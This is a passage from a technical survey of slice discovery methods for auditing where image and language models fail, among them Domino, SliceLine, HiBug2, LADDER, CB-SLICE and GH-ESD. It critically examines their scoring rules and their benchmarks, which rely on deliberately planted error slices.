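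### Where the method can break

A large γ makes Domino more likely to find errors but can make the slices less coherent. In the four-image example, γ = 10 would multiply the odds that a missed car belongs to the second component by 4¹⁰, or about a million. The car would have to lie almost 6 standard deviations below the first component's centre before its position outweighed the prediction. An embedding with 128 coordinates has more influence. If each coordinate favoured the first component by a factor of only 1.12, together they would outweigh the prediction. But a large enough γ outweighs any embedding. With one component per cell of the confusion matrix, Domino then reproduces the matrix, and extra components can only subdivide its cells. As in an error audit, the user has to compare each group of errors with similar images that the classifier got right.

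The best γ also seems to depend on the task. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10 in the paper's experiments, 40 for the ImageNet car classifier and 20 for the necktie classifier. The software's default is 1. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on the slices. Users have to judge this themselves, because they can't check which setting is right without slice labels.

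The user also has to choose how many components to fit and how many slices to return. As with k-means, too many components can split one weakness into fragments, while too few group unrelated errors together. *CB-SLICE* notes that this choice strongly affects the quality of the slices, but people often make it by rule of thumb. Starting from the confusion matrix also requires at least one component per cell, so two classes need at least 4 components, ten need 100, and the thousand classes of ImageNet need a million.

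Domino can't recover a concept that the embedding doesn't represent, whatever its settings. A radiologist may see a pattern in the bone that reports never mention, and an encoder trained on those reports is unlikely to represent it. Eyuboglu and colleagues say the training text should describe the inputs well enough to include possible correlates, such as a patient's demographics. They also warn that an embedding trained on web data may carry social biases, and ask whether Domino is less likely to find errors on underrepresented groups.

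A single embedding per image can also be too coarse. *GH-ESD* (2025) criticises slice discovery methods for measuring errors over whole images when a model has to find individual objects. If a detector misses one pedestrian in a crowded street, an embedding of the whole scene may contain little information about that pedestrian.

For these reasons, a list of slices from Domino can't show that a model has no other weaknesses. In its developers' own tests, Domino missed more than 60% of the planted slices. Like d'Eon and colleagues, Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security". Their concern is that a model may be failing on slices Domino didn't find, and they say the model's developers must still test it on representative data with accurate labels.

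## Searching for slices defined by named attributes

Domino forms its slices first and describes them afterwards. Methods that start from named attributes, such as "time of day = night", don't need a separate description step, because the rule that defines each slice also describes it.

### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* presents Slice Finder, a tool that takes a labelled table and a trained model. It divides numeric columns into ranges, such as "20 to 29" and "30 to 39" for age. A slice is a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "country = Germany and gender = male".

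Slice Finder compares the losses on a slice S with the losses on R, the rest of the data, and computes an effect size:

φ = (mean loss on S − mean loss on R) / √((σ_S² + σ_R²) / 2).

Here σ_S and σ_R are the standard deviations of the individual losses. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The main example is a model that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its average loss is 0.41 on men and 0.22 on women, which gives men an effect size of 0.28. People in professional occupations have a higher average loss than men, 0.45, but an effect size of only 0.18 because the gap is smaller. Everyone outside those occupations has an average loss of about 0.33.

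A slice must also pass Welch's t-test, which checks whether a difference in means is larger than chance would explain. If the two standard deviations are similar, the test statistic is roughly φ × √(|S| × |R| / n), where n is the size of the dataset. The 400 people with doctorates have an effect size of 0.33 and a statistic of about 6.6, which is far larger than chance would explain. Ten people with the same effect size would have a statistic of about 1. An effect size of 0.03 for the 20,000 men would be statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, so Slice Finder requires an effect to be both large enough and significant.

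The search goes level by level through a lattice, a diagram in which each slice sits below the broader slices that it refines. Slice Finder tests all slices with one condition, accepts those that pass, and adds a second condition only to those that fail. It continues until it has found the number of slices the user asked for, and it adjusts the significance test for the number of slices it has tried. With a minimum effect size of 0.4, the census model produced these five slices:

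| Slice | People | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 14,065 | 0.58 |
| Husband | 12,463 | 0.52 |
| Wife | 1,406 | 0.46 |
| Capital gain = 3,103 | 94 | 0.87 |
| Capital gain = 4,386 | 67 | 0.94 |

These conditions are easy to read, but three of the five slices describe the same weakness. The husband and wife slices together contain 13,869 people, nearly all of whom must also be in the "married" slice. Slice Finder removes a slice if its conditions include all those of an accepted slice, but it doesn't check whether two slices contain the same people. The last two slices are hard to interpret, since it isn't obvious why a model should do worse on people with a capital gain of exactly $3,103. On a set of credit card transactions with anonymised columns, the slices had conditions such as "V14 between −3.69 and −1.00", which would mean nothing to most users.

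Slice Finder can also grow a decision tree that separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. The tree divides the data into parts that don't overlap, so it can't return both "husband" and "high capital gain" if some people belong to both. On the census data, the tree's first slice was again "married", but two of the next four slices had only seven and five people, and each took at least four conditions to describe. A third approach, k-means on the census columns, grouped similar people together, but the average effect size was about zero, meaning that on average the model did no worse on these groups than on other people.

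### How fast the combinations multiply

With 20 yes-or-no attributes, the number of possible slices with up to three conditions is

| Conditions | Calculation | Slices |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 × 2 | 40 |
| Two | 190 × 4 | 760 |
| Three | 1,140 × 8 | 9,120 |

The total is 9,920. Doubling the number of attributes to 40 raises it to 82,240, and allowing any number of conditions on the original 20 raises it to 3²⁰ − 1, or about 3.5 billion.

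Each example belongs to 20 slices with one condition, 190 with two and 1,140 with three. A single misclassified image therefore adds an error to 1,350 slices, and a handful of unusual images can make hundreds of overlapping slices look bad.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, point out that Slice Finder can miss the worst slices. Once it has accepted "married", it never tests "married with a doctorate", where the errors may be much more common. They replace its thresholds with one score:

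score = α × (ē_S / ē − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / |S| − 1).

The average error is ē_S on the slice and ē on the whole dataset. The first term raises the score of slices with a high error rate, the second lowers the score of small slices, and α sets their relative weight. SliceLine returns the K highest-scoring slices that have a positive score and meet a minimum size. The default minimum is 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger. On the census data this minimum would exclude both capital-gain slices, but it would also exclude any rare subclass that makes up less than 1% of the data.

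Sagadeeva and Boehm describe the two terms as balanced at α = 0.5, which is also the default in their outline of the algorithm. At that setting, however, the formula simplifies to

n / (2|S|) × (the slice's share of all error − 1).

A slice with a share p of the data gets a positive score only if its share of the error exceeds p + (1 − p)(1 − α)/α. At α = 0.5 this threshold is 1, and no slice can contain more than all of the error, so the search would return nothing. If a model is wrong on half of a slice that makes up 2% of the data, and on 2% of everything else, the slice accounts for 34% of the errors. Its score is then positive only if α is above about 0.76, and at α = 0.95 the score is 12.6.

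SliceLine avoids counting most combinations by first calculating an upper limit on their scores. Adding a condition can only remove members from a slice, so a combination has no more members or total error than any broader slice that contains it. Suppose a model makes 300 errors on 10,000 examples, α is 0.95 and the minimum size is 100. Slice A has 400 members and 20 errors, and slice B has 600 members and 15 errors. Their overlap has at most 400 members and 15 errors. For any size from 100 to 400, its score is at most −0.96. SliceLine can therefore skip the overlap and every narrower slice inside it without looking at the data.

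If the overlap could contain as many as 60 errors, its score could reach 13.1, and SliceLine would have to count its members unless it had already found K slices that scored at least 13.1. This rule never discards a slice that could have made the final list, so SliceLine returns the true top K. Slice Finder, by contrast, stops as soon as it has enough slices that pass. *AutoSlicer* (2022) also sets a minimum slice size to reduce the search, but it keeps the statistical tests and chooses which slices to refine from a queue sorted by p-value.

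### Giving images attributes

For images, someone or something has to supply the attributes first. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to a list of attributes fixed in advance. A slice might be "gender = male and at least 90% occluded". In the version of SliceLine it describes, the error on an image can be 1 minus the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so a correct prediction made with low confidence also adds to the error. The list was short enough to search without pruning.

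*HiBug2* generates the list of attributes automatically. The user supplies labelled images, the model's predictions and a description of the task. GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image. To find attributes that vary within the dataset, HiBug2 gives GPT pairs of images and prompts it to describe the differences. To find attributes that make the task hard, it prompts GPT to name, for example, features that could make two classes easy to confuse.

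HiBug2 then defines a fixed set of allowed values, called tags, for each attribute. An earlier version, HiBug, had produced "young", "teens" and "12" as tags for age, which could spread similar people over several slices. A version of GPT that accepts images then tags every image, with "not visible" as an option. This step takes more than 95% of the running time. Tagging 10,000 images takes about half an hour with 50 queries running in parallel, but the tags can be reused for every model tested on that dataset.

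HiBug2 discards slices with fewer than ten images and builds larger combinations only from those that remain. For example, it considers "white, sitting, indoors" only if "white, sitting", "white, indoors" and "sitting, indoors" all have enough images. This made the search 115 times faster than brute force for slices with three attributes and 510 times faster for slices with four. HiBug2 also removes a slice if the model does better on it than on a broader slice that contains it, since the extra tag doesn't help explain the errors.

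The output is a ranked list of tag combinations, some of which suggest attributes a person might not have thought to check. For example, BLIP, a public model trained on images and text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object such as a zoo fence was in the picture. A ResNet18 had trouble telling white teddy bears from polar bears.

The lists are very long, though. HiBug2 counts a slice as an error slice if the model's performance on it is more than 0.2 below its overall performance. With three attributes per slice, it returned 1,086 error slices for the ResNet18 on about 4,250 images of bears. For YOLOv8, a model that locates objects in images, it returned 4,808 on 2,481 street scenes. Some of these slices are probably due to chance. If a model is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on a random group of ten images will be 60% or less about 12% of the time.

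Comparing the lists for different models gives some idea of why the models fail. Among the worst tenth of slices, the average overlap was 86% for four object detectors but 31% for three bear classifiers. *HiBug2* takes this to mean that the detectors fail on objects that are inherently hard to locate, while the classifiers' mistakes depend more on their training data. That seems plausible, although the classifiers also differed more in how they were trained. ResNet18 was trained on ImageNet's bear pictures, while BLIP and CLIP were not explicitly trained on them.

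### Wrong tags and missing attributes

*HiBug2* acknowledges that GPT sometimes assigns the wrong tag but argues that a few wrong tags are unlikely to change a slice's average performance. This is reasonable for common attributes but not for rare ones. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 images have some attribute, and the tagger is right 95% of the time whether or not an image has it. It correctly tags 190 of the 200 images, but it also tags 490 images that don't have the attribute, and these make up 72% of the resulting slice. If the model is wrong on half of the images with the attribute and on 2% of the others, its error rate on the tagged slice is only 15%. That is about 12 points above the overall error rate, so HiBug2's 20-point threshold would miss the slice, even though the error rate is 48 points higher on images with the attribute than on the others.

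Tagging mistakes can also create slices. A dark, blurry photograph is hard for both the tagger and the model. If the tagger tends to label the animals in such photographs "black", the slice of black animals will have a high error rate that has little to do with their colour.

Searching by tag can't reveal a weakness that depends on an attribute missing from the list. HiBug2 tries to extend the search in two ways, by replacing a tag in a known error slice with a similar one and by asking GPT to suggest difficult combinations. The models did worse on the suggested slices than overall, by 7.6% to 64.6% depending on the task and method. Both techniques can suggest combinations that are missing from the validation images, but only from attributes already on the list. If no attribute records the presence of a chest drain, neither technique can suggest a slice defined by it.

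### LADDER

*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gets its attributes from text about the kind of images being tested, such as captions or radiology reports. It takes as input a classifier, labelled images and a collection of sentences, and works on one class at a time.

1. Learn a mapping from the classifier's features to an embedding shared by images and text, and apply it to all images in the class.
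2. Subtract the average embedding of the misclassified images from that of the correctly classified ones.
3. Retrieve the 100 or 200 sentences whose embeddings best match the difference.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, which proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on and writes test sentences for each.
5. Score every image by its similarity to the test sentences. The low-scoring images form a candidate slice, which counts as an error slice if its error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class.

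Subtracting in this order works well for slices whose members lack something, which Domino has trouble describing. For collapsed lungs, the difference points towards whatever is more common in the cases the model gets right, and the retrieved sentences mention chest tubes. The language model can then generate the hypothesis that the classifier depends on tubes, and the low-scoring images show patients who seem not to have one.

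The language model takes only text as input, and Ghosh and colleagues put the total cost at about $28. The model can also propose attributes from information not visible in the image. LADDER used metadata and the headers of medical image files to identify the patient's age, breast implants, the view, and a setting that determines how pixel values translate into brightness.

LADDER can still miss an attribute if the sentences never mention it or if few of the errors involve it. An attribute that distinguishes only 5% of the misclassified images shifts their average only a twentieth as much as it would if it distinguished all of them, so other differences may determine which sentences LADDER retrieves. The similarity scores can also be wrong, as tags can. They come from the classifier's own features, so if those features contain little information about tubes, LADDER can't reliably separate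 patients with tubes from those without.

### CB-SLICE

*CB-SLICE* (2026) avoids a separate tagger by using a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named attributes itself. The model first estimates whether each concept on a list, such as "blond hair" or "lake background", is present, and then predicts the label from those estimates alone. Its training data must include labels for both concepts and classes.

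The method collects the model's errors on validation data and looks for concepts that could have influenced them. Let ĉ be the estimated probability that a concept is present, and ŷ the predicted distribution over classes. Let ŷ₀ and ŷ₁ be the predictions after someone sets the concept to "absent" or "present". The score for the concept is

T = (1 − ĉ) × D(ŷ₀ ‖ ŷ) + ĉ × D(ŷ₁ ‖ ŷ),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For each class, CB-SLICE averages T over the errors and keeps the concepts with the highest averages. It then fits a Gaussian mixture to the model's estimates for these concepts, with extra terms that favour groups whose members share the same true concepts and the same mistakes. To describe a group, it changes each concept again and lists the ones that most affect whether an image belongs to the group.

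The output shows whether each listed concept is present and whether the model predicted it correctly, which separates errors in recognizing concepts from errors that occur even when the concepts are recognized correctly. In a task where a model adds two handwritten digits, one group contained pairs in which the model misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave the sum as 5 instead of 6. In another group, the model read both digits correctly as 1 but still got the sum wrong. The pairs in that group weren't red, while 90% of the pairs of ones in the training data were. A developer might respond to the first group by adding more varied examples of 3, and to the second by adding more pairs of ones that aren't red.

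The first step can overlook concepts about which the model is confidently wrong, because the formula for T never uses the concept's true value. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% probability of a collapsed lung and a 10% probability of a drain. Setting "drain" to present would raise the 30% to 90%, and setting it to absent would lower it to 25%. Then T is 0.085. If the model instead gives a 1% probability of a drain and a 26% probability of a collapsed lung, T falls to 0.009. If the patient does have a drain, the model is more wrong about it in the second case, but the concept gets a much lower score.

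CB-SLICE also forms its groups from errors only, so the groups don't show how often the model succeeds on similar images. One group, described by "medium size" and "lake", consisted of land birds that the model misclassified as water birds. But the model classifies about 80% of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone doesn't explain the errors. The researchers had to go back to the full dataset to find that 94% of medium-sized birds are water birds.

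*CB-SLICE* reports that its main limitation is incomplete or inaccurate concept labels. The developer must also train a concept bottleneck model. If the product itself uses an ordinary network, the two models may fail on different cases.

### GH-ESD

Tags describe an object but not its relation to other objects. The tags "bicycle" and "partly hidden" can apply both to a bicycle behind a person and to one behind a parked car, but a detector may miss only the one behind the person. *GH-ESD* therefore uses whole phrases, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or "a dumpster that looks like a truck". It tests them on individual objects instead of whole images.

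The input is a set of images with the true and predicted location of each object. A language model lists situations that are likely to be difficult for the task. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, also describes regions in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. For every hypothesis and object, GH-ESD then asks the vision-language model whether the phrase fits and computes

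match = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for answering "yes" and "no". The match lies between 0 and 1.

If a hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as objects match it more closely. GH-ESD sorts the objects with a match score above 0.5, moves a window along the list and fits a straight line to the errors in each window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope is above 0.2. It rejected "very distant cars", for which the errors showed no consistent trend. It could not test "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples.

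*GH-ESD* describes this as a test for a consistent increase, but one steep window is enough to pass. Windows can contain as few as five objects. If five objects have matches of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 and only the last is an error, the slope is 20, a hundred times the threshold. The only value the text gives for an object-level hypothesis is much lower, 1.32 for partly hidden faces, so the windows probably covered a wider range of matches. A stricter alternative based on rank correlation performed about equally well in the researchers' own comparison.

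On a benchmark for object detection, GH-ESD returned 102 slices, compared with 3,666 for HiBug2, so its list is much easier for a person to check. Most of the useful hypotheses came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from this source alone gave an average precision-at-10 (the share of a slice's ten highest-ranked members that belong to the known slice) of 0.62. Those from image descriptions gave 0.21, and the two together gave 0.73. GH-ESD may therefore be better at finding familiar difficulties than quirks of one dataset. *GH-ESD* acknowledges that its hypotheses may be incomplete, and the method can't test those for which the dataset has too few examples.

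### Language models as the systems under test

A language model that does well on a mathematics benchmark overall may fail most questions about probability. To look for such weaknesses, *EvalTree* (2025) groups benchmark questions by the skill they require.

EvalTree prompts a language model to describe the skill that each question tests, and a second model turns the descriptions into embeddings. A clustering algorithm repeatedly divides the questions into smaller groups, producing a tree with the whole benchmark at the top and single questions at the bottom. A language model then describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the groups below it. EvalTree computes the tested model's performance at every point in the tree, so a user can start with a broad skill and follow the low scores down to a narrower one.

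This method starts with naming, as HiBug2 does, but forms its groups by clustering, so users still have to check whether each summary fits the questions in its group. Clustering also limits the number of groups. If every group splits into at least two parts, a benchmark of 1,000 questions has at most 999 groups, whereas 20 yes-or-no attributes allow 9,920 slices with up to three conditions.

However, a tree puts each question in only one branch. Suppose a model makes mistakes whenever a problem contains negative numbers. If the descriptions mention algebra, geometry and probability but not negative numbers, the errors will be spread across all three branches, and the model may not look unusually weak on any of them. A question's length or language can also cause errors, but a description of the required skill may not mention either.

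Measuring performance at each point requires a score for every answer. Scoring is simple for multiple-choice questions, where any choice other than the correct one is an error. For free text, a developer can compare the final number in a mathematics answer with the known solution, or run generated code against tests. Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so a person or another language model has to judge them, and an error is whatever the judge marks as inadequate.

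A judge that is stricter on one topic can make the tested model look weak there. Suppose 10% of the model's answers on every topic are truly inadequate, and the judge rejects all of them. If it also rejects 5% of the good answers on most topics but 25% of the good answers on law, the measured error rate is 14.5% on most topics and 32.5% on law. A developer could check for this by having lawyers grade a sample of the law answers the judge rejected.

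## How often methods recover slices that are known in advance

A developer who runs a slice discovery method on an ordinary model can't tell how many error slices the method missed, because nobody has a complete list of them. Researchers therefore plant slices. They choose a group of examples, make a model fail on it, hide the group's labels from the method, and check whether the method returns the group.

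### How to plant a slice

Planting a slice starts with a dataset that has more labels than the classifier needs. ImageNet arranges its 1,000 classes in a hierarchy, and CelebA records 40 attributes for every face. A slice of all the examples that share a label is already coherent, so the test can measure coherence without human judges.

Eyuboglu and colleagues altered datasets to create rare, correlation and noisy-label slices. They trained a network on each altered dataset and kept it only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere. They call each combination of dataset, model and planted slice a setting.

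A model trained this way may also fail on groups that nobody planted, and a method that finds one of them would get no credit for it. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore also built settings with simulated predictions. They drew each predicted probability at random from a distribution that depends only on the image's label and whether the image is in the slice. For photographs, the simulated classifier has a sensitivity and specificity of 40% inside the slice and 75% outside it. The errors outside the slice follow no pattern, so there is probably no other coherent slice.

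A rare slice is hard to find even with simulated predictions, because it contributes so few of the errors. If it makes up 1% of a class, its share of that class's errors is

0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.25) = 2.4%.

At 10% of the class, the share is 21%. Scores were generally lower on rare slices than on the other two types, with both simulated predictions and trained models.

### Domino's benchmark

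The benchmark has 1,235 settings with trained models:

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG recordings | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

Each method finds slices in the validation set and then applies them to the test set. The score is precision-at-10, the share of a returned slice's ten highest-ranked test examples that belong to the planted slice. If a method returns several slices, only the one with the highest share is counted.

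Domino identified 36% of the planted slices. Eyuboglu and colleagues report a 12-point improvement over earlier methods in their abstract, which implies that those methods identified 24%, but their introduction says that existing methods found no more than 23%. They don't say how precise a returned slice had to be to count as identified, so the 36% is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how often Domino will find a weakness. The 36% also depends on the mix of settings, 57% of which have correlation slices.

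### Which part of Domino helps

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the effect of the embedding by changing it while keeping Domino's mixture model fixed. With simulated predictions, embeddings trained with text had the highest mean precision-at-10.

| Data | Embedding trained with text | Embedding trained without text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.57 (CLIP) | 0.48 (BiT) |
| Chest X-rays | 0.77 (ConVIRT) | 0.70 (BiT) |
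| EEG recordings | 0.70 (EEG-CLIP) | 0.53 (seizure classifier) |

On photographs, even features from an untrained network scored about 0.34. These features contain little information about concepts, so part of every score probably comes from the labels and predictions that the mixture model also uses.

With trained models, CLIP did no better than BiT on photographs. Both beat the classifier's own features by nearly 15 points, which suggests that using a large outside network helped more than CLIP's training on text did. The classifier's features came much closer to the other two on correlation slices. A model that relies on chest drains has to encode information about them, but it need not represent a rare subclass.

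In another comparison, Eyuboglu and colleagues ran several slicing algorithms on the same cross-modal embedding. On rare and noisy-label slices in photographs, Domino's mixture model had a mean precision-at-10 of 0.64, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. On correlation slices, the mixture model scored lower than ConfusionSDM, the baseline that only sorts examples by true and predicted class.

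The baseline does well because a correlation slice contains exactly the examples that a model relying on the attribute gets wrong. In the invented table of chest scans, these are the 100 untreated patients and the 190 healthy people with drains. Sorting the scans by true and predicted class separates these into two groups with perfect precision, which no embedding can improve on. Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. But the matrix doesn't show what the missed patients have in common, so someone still has to notice the connection with drains.

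Weak correlations cause a different problem, because they produce very large slices. Suppose the label and the attribute each occur in half of the images and have a correlation of 0.2, the bottom of the benchmark's range. The slice where they disagree then holds 40% of the images. A random group of ten images would have an expected precision of 0.4, and the best of ten such groups would average about 0.64. A score of 0.64 on this slice is therefore no evidence that a method works, though it would be impressive on a slice that holds 1% of the data.

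Domino also tries to name each slice it finds by ranking thousands of phrases. On photographs, the top phrase was the planted slice's name or a synonym for 41.0% of correlation slices, 39.0% of noisy-label slices and 34.7% of rare slices. The 35% reported in the abstract matches only the result for rare slices. The right name was among the top ten phrases for about half of the slices (48.7% to 57.4%, depending on the type). A user who doesn't already know the right name would have to choose among the ten.

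### What precision-at-10 leaves out

Suppose a classifier fails on 200 photographs of racing cars, and a method returns a slice made up of ten of these photographs. The method's precision-at-10 is 10/10 = 1, a perfect score, but the slice covers only 10/200 = 5% of the failures.

The missing 95% can lead a user to the wrong conclusion. If the ten cars all happen to be red, the user might decide that the model has trouble with red racing cars and collect more pictures of them. Plumb and colleagues point to examples like this among Domino's published results. The images for a planted slice of people wearing glasses were all of men, and those for a slice of smiling people were all of women. A user could easily conclude that the model has a gender bias when it doesn't.

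Precision-at-10 is also unaffected by images ranked below tenth. If the method returned 2,000 photographs with ten racing cars at the top, it would get the same perfect score even if the other 1,990 were ordinary street scenes that the classifier handles well.

Measuring coverage as well would catch the first of these problems, but it requires a rule for matching the returned slices to the known ones. *GH-ESD* avoids recall on its own benchmark because a method may split one known slice into several or merge several into one, and the result then depends heavily on the matching rule. If a model is known to fail on zebras and a method returns "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", an evaluator might give the method full credit or might penalise it for leaving the user to combine the two.

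### SpotCheck

Plumb and colleagues give full credit in the zebra case. In their definition, a returned slice belongs to a planted slice if a large enough share of the returned slice's members come from the planted one. A method discovers a planted slice if the returned slices that belong to it together contain a large enough share of its members. The discovery rate is the share of planted slices that a method discovers, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned slices that belong to no planted slice. With both thresholds at 80%, the ten racing cars would belong to the planted slice but would not be enough for the method to discover it.

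A false discovery rate makes sense only if the researchers know every error slice. Plumb and colleagues therefore built SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of shapes and text for a classifier that has to tell whether each one contains a square. In each dataset, six to eight features vary at random, such as the colour of the square or the presence of a circle. A planted slice is a combination of five to seven feature values, for example pictures with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. The team mislabelled every training picture in the planted slices. The resulting models were right about 99% of the time outside the planted slices and almost never inside them, which rules out any other large weakness.

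They ran 100 such experiments, each with one to three planted slices, and let each method return ten slices. They also ran a version with photographs from COCO, a large public collection, in which the classifier had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. The planted slices were groups such as zebras or elephants with people. Because photographs are harder, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

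| Method | Discovery rate, SpotCheck | False discovery rate, SpotCheck | Discovery rate, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

PlaneSpot is the team's own method. Its lead over Domino on COCO is small relative to the standard error of 0.05 on each method's rate. Domino did better when the model had a single, broadly defined planted slice, such as zebras.

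The false discovery rates are probably too low for all four methods. They exclude experiments in which a method discovered nothing, and they count only as many of a method's top-ranked slices as it needed to reach its discovery rate. A user who read all ten slices might find more false ones.

Discovery rates are much lower on COCO despite the easier thresholds, and much of the gap may be because more of the errors fall outside the planted slices. In SpotCheck, if there is only one planted slice and it holds 3% of the pictures, it accounts for about three quarters of all the errors. On COCO, Plumb and colleagues kept an experiment if recall was at least 20 points lower on each planted slice than outside it, so many more of the errors can fall outside the planted slices.

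Domino also overtook Spotlight on COCO. Swapping the two methods' embeddings showed that Domino's use of CLIP explained part of the change. CLIP was trained on web photographs, which resemble COCO's images far more than they resemble coloured squares.

### What lowers the discovery rate

All four methods found a smaller share of the planted slices when a model had two or three of them instead of one, and their false discovery rates rose. Plumb and colleagues note that Domino's benchmark plants only one slice per model. Most real models probably have more than one weakness, so the benchmark may overstate how well slice discovery methods work in practice.

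The methods often merge planted slices. Plumb and colleagues examined the images in the planted slices that each method missed in SpotCheck. Between 33% (for Spotlight) and 57% (for PlaneSpot) of these images were in returned slices that consisted mostly of failures but mixed several planted slices. The embedding doesn't seem to cause the merging. They also inspected PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map in ten experiments where it had merged slices heavily, and in eight of them a person could easily see the planted slices as separate groups.

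Every method except Spotlight also has more trouble finding narrow slices. Each extra feature value in a slice's definition roughly halves the number of pictures that match it, so a slice with seven values holds about a quarter as many pictures as one with five. On COCO, all four methods did worse on slices that combine objects, such as elephants with people, than on slices defined by a single kind of object.

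The effects of the number of slices and their narrowness are hard to separate in photographs. In 25 of the first 90 COCO experiments, the network failed to learn at least one planted weakness. These failures were more common for narrow slices when several were planted, so the models with three planted slices had a larger share of broad ones. Plumb and colleagues therefore varied one factor at a time in further experiments, and having more slices or narrower ones still lowered the discovery rate.

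The kind of feature that defines a slice also affects how often methods find it. All the methods were less likely to find slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper or lower half of the picture. PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which search the classifier's own features, were less sensitive to the kind of feature defining the slice than Domino and Barlow, which rely on an outside network.

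Every method also has a setting that strongly affects its discovery rate. Plumb and colleagues tuned each one on 20 extra SpotCheck experiments:

| Method | Setting | Best discovery rate | Worst discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight on confidence | 0.95 (at 0.025) | 0.57 (at 0) |
| Spotlight | Minimum size | 0.88 (at 1% or 2%) | 0.48 (at 4%) |
| Domino | γ | 0.72 (at 10) | 0.48 (at 5) |
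| Barlow | Depth of tree | 0.48 (at 11) | 0.07 (at 3) |

Domino's software sets γ to 1 by default, which is below the tested range. An average discovery rate can also hide differences between settings. Spotlight's rate was the same at minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings found slices of different narrowness, so any single setting may miss some of a model's weaknesses. The published rates come from tuned methods, and tuning requires known slices, which a developer with an ordinary model doesn't have.

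### The comparison in CB-SLICE

*CB-SLICE* compares its method with five others on four datasets, each with two known slices. In Waterbirds, these are the usual water birds on land and land birds on water. MetaShift has photos of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors, so its known slices are outdoor cats and indoor dogs. In MNIST-Sum, where the model adds two handwritten digits, the known slices are pairs of ones that aren't red and pairs of twos, which are rare. On CelebA, the model predicts sex, and one known slice is blond men. The other is unclear, because the text describes it as women with heavy makeup, but the accuracy table singles out women without lipstick.

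The table below gives precision-at-10 and purity, in that order. Purity is the share of the whole returned slice that belongs to the known slice. The results are for concept bottleneck models trained first on concepts and then on labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | MNIST-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB-SLICE | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.95 / 0.90 |
| Domino | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.20 |
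| GEORGE | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.17 / 0.09 |
| HiBug2 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Spotlight | 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.09 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| K-means | 0.11 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.08 |

The formula for the second score divides by the size of the returned slice, although the score's description is easy to misread as coverage of the known slice. Neither score measures coverage, so the ten racing cars would get 1.00 on both. *CB-SLICE* defends this choice by arguing that a small, pure slice can isolate a distinct failure within a broad group.

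Purity does show when matched slices contain many images from outside the known slices. On Waterbirds, Domino's ten top-ranked images had a precision of 0.72, but only 17% of the images in the matched slices belonged to the known slices.

CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it forms slices only from misclassified images. The validation set for Waterbirds has 3,696 images, and the published accuracies allow an estimate of how many the model gets wrong in each group:

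| Group | Images | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds on land | 2,722 | 3 |
| Land birds on water | 155 | 28 |
| Water birds on land | 44 | 23 |
| Water birds on water | 775 | 61 |

The two known slices make up 5% of the images but 44% of the errors. Sorting the errors by true class, with no clustering, gives a group of 31 land birds, 28 of them on water, and a group of 84 water birds, 23 of them on land. Their purities are 0.90 and 0.27. The average, 0.59, is more than three times Domino's figure and not far below CB-SLICE's 0.70. The comparison doesn't include this baseline, although essentially the same one beat Domino on correlation slices in 2022.

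The number of slices differs as well. *CB-SLICE* used the silhouette score to choose it for Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight and k-means, which gave Domino four slices on Waterbirds and two on CelebA. For its own method, it used a different criterion, which gave 10 and 16. Only the best match for each known slice counts, so a method with more slices has more chances to match one. Dividing 3,696 images into four slices also puts 924 in each on average, and the 44 water birds on land could make up at most 5% of a slice that size.

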